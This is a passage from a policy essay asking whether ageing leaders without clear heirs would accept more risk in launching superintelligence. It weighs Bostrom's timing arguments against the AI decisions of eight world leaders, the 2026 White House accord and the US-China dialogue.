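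If the older ruler died while the risk stood at 49 percent, an heir with 35 years left to live would have a selfish reason to postpone the launch for about eight years. Bostrom describes a related danger that the launch could be delayed endlessly if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting. Elderly rulers would not fit that pattern, and rivalry between states makes endless delay less likely.

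### Medicine that does not need superintelligence

A ruler who expects other research to extend his life has a reason to wait for safer AI. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that would reduce age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. Most people could then expect to live for many more decades, and it might make sense to postpone superintelligence for 50 years. Their risk of dying during those 50 years would be no higher than their current risk of dying during a delay of less than ten years.

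The timing is less favourable for an old ruler, because he has to survive until the treatment arrives. Suppose the treatment would give a ruler with ten years left the yearly risk of death of someone with 35 years left. If he could have it today, he would delay launching superintelligence until the AI risk fell from 50 percent to 21 percent. If he had to wait for the treatment, it would need to arrive within about three years to justify a delay. If it would take longer, he would do better to launch within months, even if he believed the treatment would work.

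## What ageing and young leaders have done about AI so far

The record so far gives little support to the idea that age, a legacy motive or an unsettled succession makes leaders more tolerant of AI risk. If any of these did, older leaders and those without a clear successor should resist safety limits more than others in similar positions. Donald Trump, the oldest leader of a major AI power, has resisted limits most openly, but Joe Biden imposed some at the same age. Xi Jinping, who has no clear successor, has agreed to talks about AI's dangers.

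### The record to December 2026

The table covers eight leaders, from oldest to youngest. It includes Rishi Sunak, who left office in 2024, because as Britain's prime minister he spoke unusually directly about losing control of AI. For three of the others, it gives only their governments' endorsement of the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union issued at Sunak's summit in November 2023. The declaration warned that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A government's endorsement is much weaker evidence of what its leader believes than the leader's own words.

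| Leader | Age in early December 2026 | Succession | Main AI decisions | Stated view of the dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, United States | 80 | Vice president would take over; cannot run again | Revoked Biden's safety order; agreed a voluntary accord with companies | Called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, then said the risks were manageable |
| Narendra Modi, India | 76 | No named successor; his party would choose | Funded a national AI programme; hosted a summit in 2026 | Said in 2025 that humans alone hold the key to their future |
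| Vladimir Putin, Russia | 74 | No named successor | Approved a national AI strategy in 2019 | Said in 2024 that states would agree on rules once they recognized a threat |
| Xi Jinping, China | 73 | No named successor | Oversaw rules for public AI services; agreed to talks with the United States | Warned in 2025 of unprecedented risks and called for controllable AI |
| Mohamed bin Zayed, UAE | 65 | His son, named in 2023 | Backed a 5 GW data-centre campus | Government endorsed the Bletchley Declaration |
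| Emmanuel Macron, France | 48 | Election in 2027; cannot run again | Sought lighter European rules for general-purpose models; hosted a summit in 2025 | Government endorsed the Bletchley Declaration |
| Rishi Sunak, Britain (until 2024) | 43 at his 2023 summit | His party or the voters would choose | Hosted the first AI safety summit; created a state institute to test models | Said that in extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI |
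| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 41 | Heir to the king; no named heir of his own | Launched Humain and chairs it | Government endorsed the Bletchley Declaration |

The older leaders in this group are not clearly more resistant to limits on AI than the younger ones. Sunak worried about losing control of AI but said Britain would not rush to regulate it. In 2023, Macron's government wanted developers of general-purpose models to follow codes of conduct instead of binding European rules. Putin's public remarks became more cautious as he aged. In 2017, when he was 64, he told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. At 71, he compared AI with nuclear weapons and predicted an international agreement to regulate it, though that prediction does not commit him to anything.

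Even a clear pattern among eight leaders, four of whom are over 70, would prove little. Suppose a researcher judged that four of the eight resisted safety limits. If age had no effect, at least three of those four would be over 70 about 24 percent of the time by chance.

### How Trump's position changed

Trump's position changed several times in 2026, although his age and term limit stayed almost the same. In June, he ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced models before release, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for leading companies to slow down, and Trump rejected greater oversight (PBS News, *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls*, 2026). He said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push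 for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

That month, he also phoned Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that he told the audience "the whole thing is a hoax," referring to the danger of AI taking over the world.

By November, Trump sounded more flexible. Asked on CBS's *60 Minutes* whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, he said the risks were manageable and added, "I don't mind guardrails". But he did not want rules that would put the country in "a deep second position", according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. The election explains his change of tone better than his age does, because his party had just lost both houses of Congress and he would need Democratic votes for any new law.

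Trump's interviewer, Ross Douthat, told him that some AI executives put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 percent. Lautier reports in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* that Trump thought the risk less real than people claim and said China would get the technology anyway. He wanted the Justice Department to manage the danger, and said he had told the head of one large company to prepare for prison. The threat of prosecution might deter some carelessness, but prosecution comes too late if the first serious accident is irreversible.

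These answers are better evidence of how large Trump thinks the risk is than of how much risk he would accept. A president who would accept a 5 percent chance of catastrophe but thinks the chance is 1 percent would refuse to slow down, while one who would accept 20 percent but thinks the chance is 30 percent would want to stop. The first president is more averse to risk, even though his policy looks more reckless. Age could also affect a leader's estimate of the risk, for example by making him slower to learn from new evidence, but nothing in the interview shows that this happened to Trump.

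### What he has said about being remembered

In the same interview, Douthat asked Trump about death, and Trump said "I hope I'm missed" (Adams, 2026, *Trump ‘60 Minutes’ Interview Goes Off Rails With Wild Death Questions*). According to TheWrap's *Trump Grilled on Midterm Losses, His Own Mortality in ‘60 Minutes’ Interview*, Douthat had to explain that he was asking what would happen to Trump after death, not how people would remember him. Trump's hope of being missed suggests that he cares about his reputation after he dies, but he did not connect it with AI.

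On 29 September, the president ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed, which may be a sign of a legacy motive. A new name could outlast his presidency and remind people of him, but it doesn't make any AI system more dangerous. He usually gives China as his reason for moving fast, and has done so in interviews, at a conference and at a summit. No published record of his private discussions shows whether he gives his advisers the same reason.

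### The accord of 29 September

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and to prevent the models from breaking into computer systems. At each company, an internal team and an independent outside auditor will each check that the monitoring works, and a board committee will review both sets of findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement.

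CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date. As the White House described them, none of these steps gives officials the power to stop a release. When the accord was signed, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

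A government task force that Trump announced on 4 October is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities after about 120 days, in early February. If it recommends binding rules, Trump would have to accept or reject a real restriction, which would test him more directly than the accord did.

The accord therefore fits the prediction only loosely. The 80-year-old president preferred promises to law, but Vice President JD Vance, who is 42, praised the administration's choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). This is weak evidence of Vance's own views, because a vice president rarely contradicts the president in public.

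### The dialogue with China

Trump and Xi agreed at their September summit to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

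The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the plans in a speech in November. Each government would have a direct channel to warn the other about serious AI incidents. They would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* also reports that he warned that neither country should have illusions about their differences.

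Trump and Xi met again in China later that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, but neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to decide faster than its enemies. A commander under attack would then have a strong reason to accept a machine's advice without checking it.

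At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good", but added that "we have to be careful". His speech is compatible with his agreement with Xi, because sharing warnings and test methods does not require either country to slow down.

Xi had made a similar promise in November 2024, when he and Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi was 71 and Biden was 81. Old leaders, one of them without an heir, have agreed to limits on military AI twice in two years. This counts against the strongest form of the prediction, that such rulers resist every restraint, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a limit that took away a military or commercial advantage.

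### Why these cases cannot isolate age

Biden and Trump are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because they governed the same country, faced the same Chinese rival and dealt with many of the same companies. In October 2023, at 80, Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, at 78, and in December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Their political parties explain these opposite policies more easily than age does, since the two men were nearly the same age.

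Members of Congress also disagree in ways that age does not explain. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders, then 84, called for a moratorium on new data centres. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a 34-year-old Democrat, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Vance is much closer in age to Ansari than to Trump, but he defends Trump's policy.

Rivalry between states gives leaders of any age a reason to resist limits on AI. Analysts interviewed for CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* warned that the US-China race could drive humanity "off a cliff". Trump's argument depends partly on his claim that China has no guardrails. Xiao Qian, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University, disputes this in *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026), published by 环球时报 (Global Times), saying that China already has a fairly complete set of AI rules, including special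 ones for humanlike systems and AI agents. China's Communist Party owns the newspaper, but the rules do exist. However, many of them cover what AI services may say and do to users, so they might not prevent a loss of control over a much more capable system.

Strategy does not explain all of Trump's decisions either. His administration has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced H200 processors to China under licence. A president interested only in beating China would probably have refused, so Nvidia's lobbying or the income from exports may have influenced him.

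The two countries also hold different positions in the race, so a US president who accepts a slowdown may give up a lead, while a Chinese ruler may gain time to catch up. Xi could therefore support talks for strategic reasons even if he were personally willing to take large risks.

Regime type also varies with age and succession in this small group. Putin and Xi have no named heirs and few domestic constraints, whereas Macron must leave office on a known date. Trump said in the *60 Minutes* interview that whatever Xi says is law and that his own power does not go quite that far. Courts, Congress and state governments constrain Trump, so American policy reflects more than his own preferences.

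### Who takes the technical risks

American companies, not the president, decide how to train, test and release their models, and the accord leaves those choices with them. Their decisions also affect Britain, France and the Emirates, which rely heavily on American models or chips. Private companies also build many of China's leading models, but the party can overrule them.

The executives are mostly much younger than Trump. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who are in their early forties, supported slowing development in September, as did Musk, who is 55. The older president refused what the younger executives requested, as the prediction implies. But they also know the technology far better than he does, and they have commercial interests. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is investigating several AI companies, has warned that companies could use safety concerns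 to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. Altman and Amodei kept building more powerful systems while calling for restraint.

### What would be a better test

A better test would follow one country through a change of leader while its strategy, governing party and AI industry stayed the same. Britain came close in July 2026, when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer without a change of party. But Burnham is only about seven years younger, so any effect of age would probably be too small to notice. If Vance replaced Trump during this term, the new president would be 38 years younger, while the party and the rivalry with China would stay the same. A sudden change in policy on AI testing would then be some evidence that age matters, though Vance might have made the change to win the next election.

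Researchers would also need many more cases. Suppose that 60 percent of leaders aged 70 or over would block a binding rule on safety testing, compared with 40 percent of younger leaders. A study would need about 95 leaders in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Pew counted only 51 leaders aged 70 or over worldwide, and most of their countries have no company that trains the most advanced models.

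Researchers could get a larger sample by studying American governors, who sign or veto AI bills and sometimes win office by very small margins. They could compare states that narrowly elected an older governor with states that narrowly elected a younger one, as Bertoli and colleagues did for countries and wars. They would have to account for the content of each bill. For example, Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024, when he was 56, and signed a milder one a year later.

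Private records would also help, as Kennedy's tapes helped show his motives for the Moon landing. If minutes showed that a ruler dropped a testing requirement soon after learning he was dying, while his advisers' estimates of the danger and of his rivals' progress stayed the same, they would be much stronger evidence than any public statement so far.
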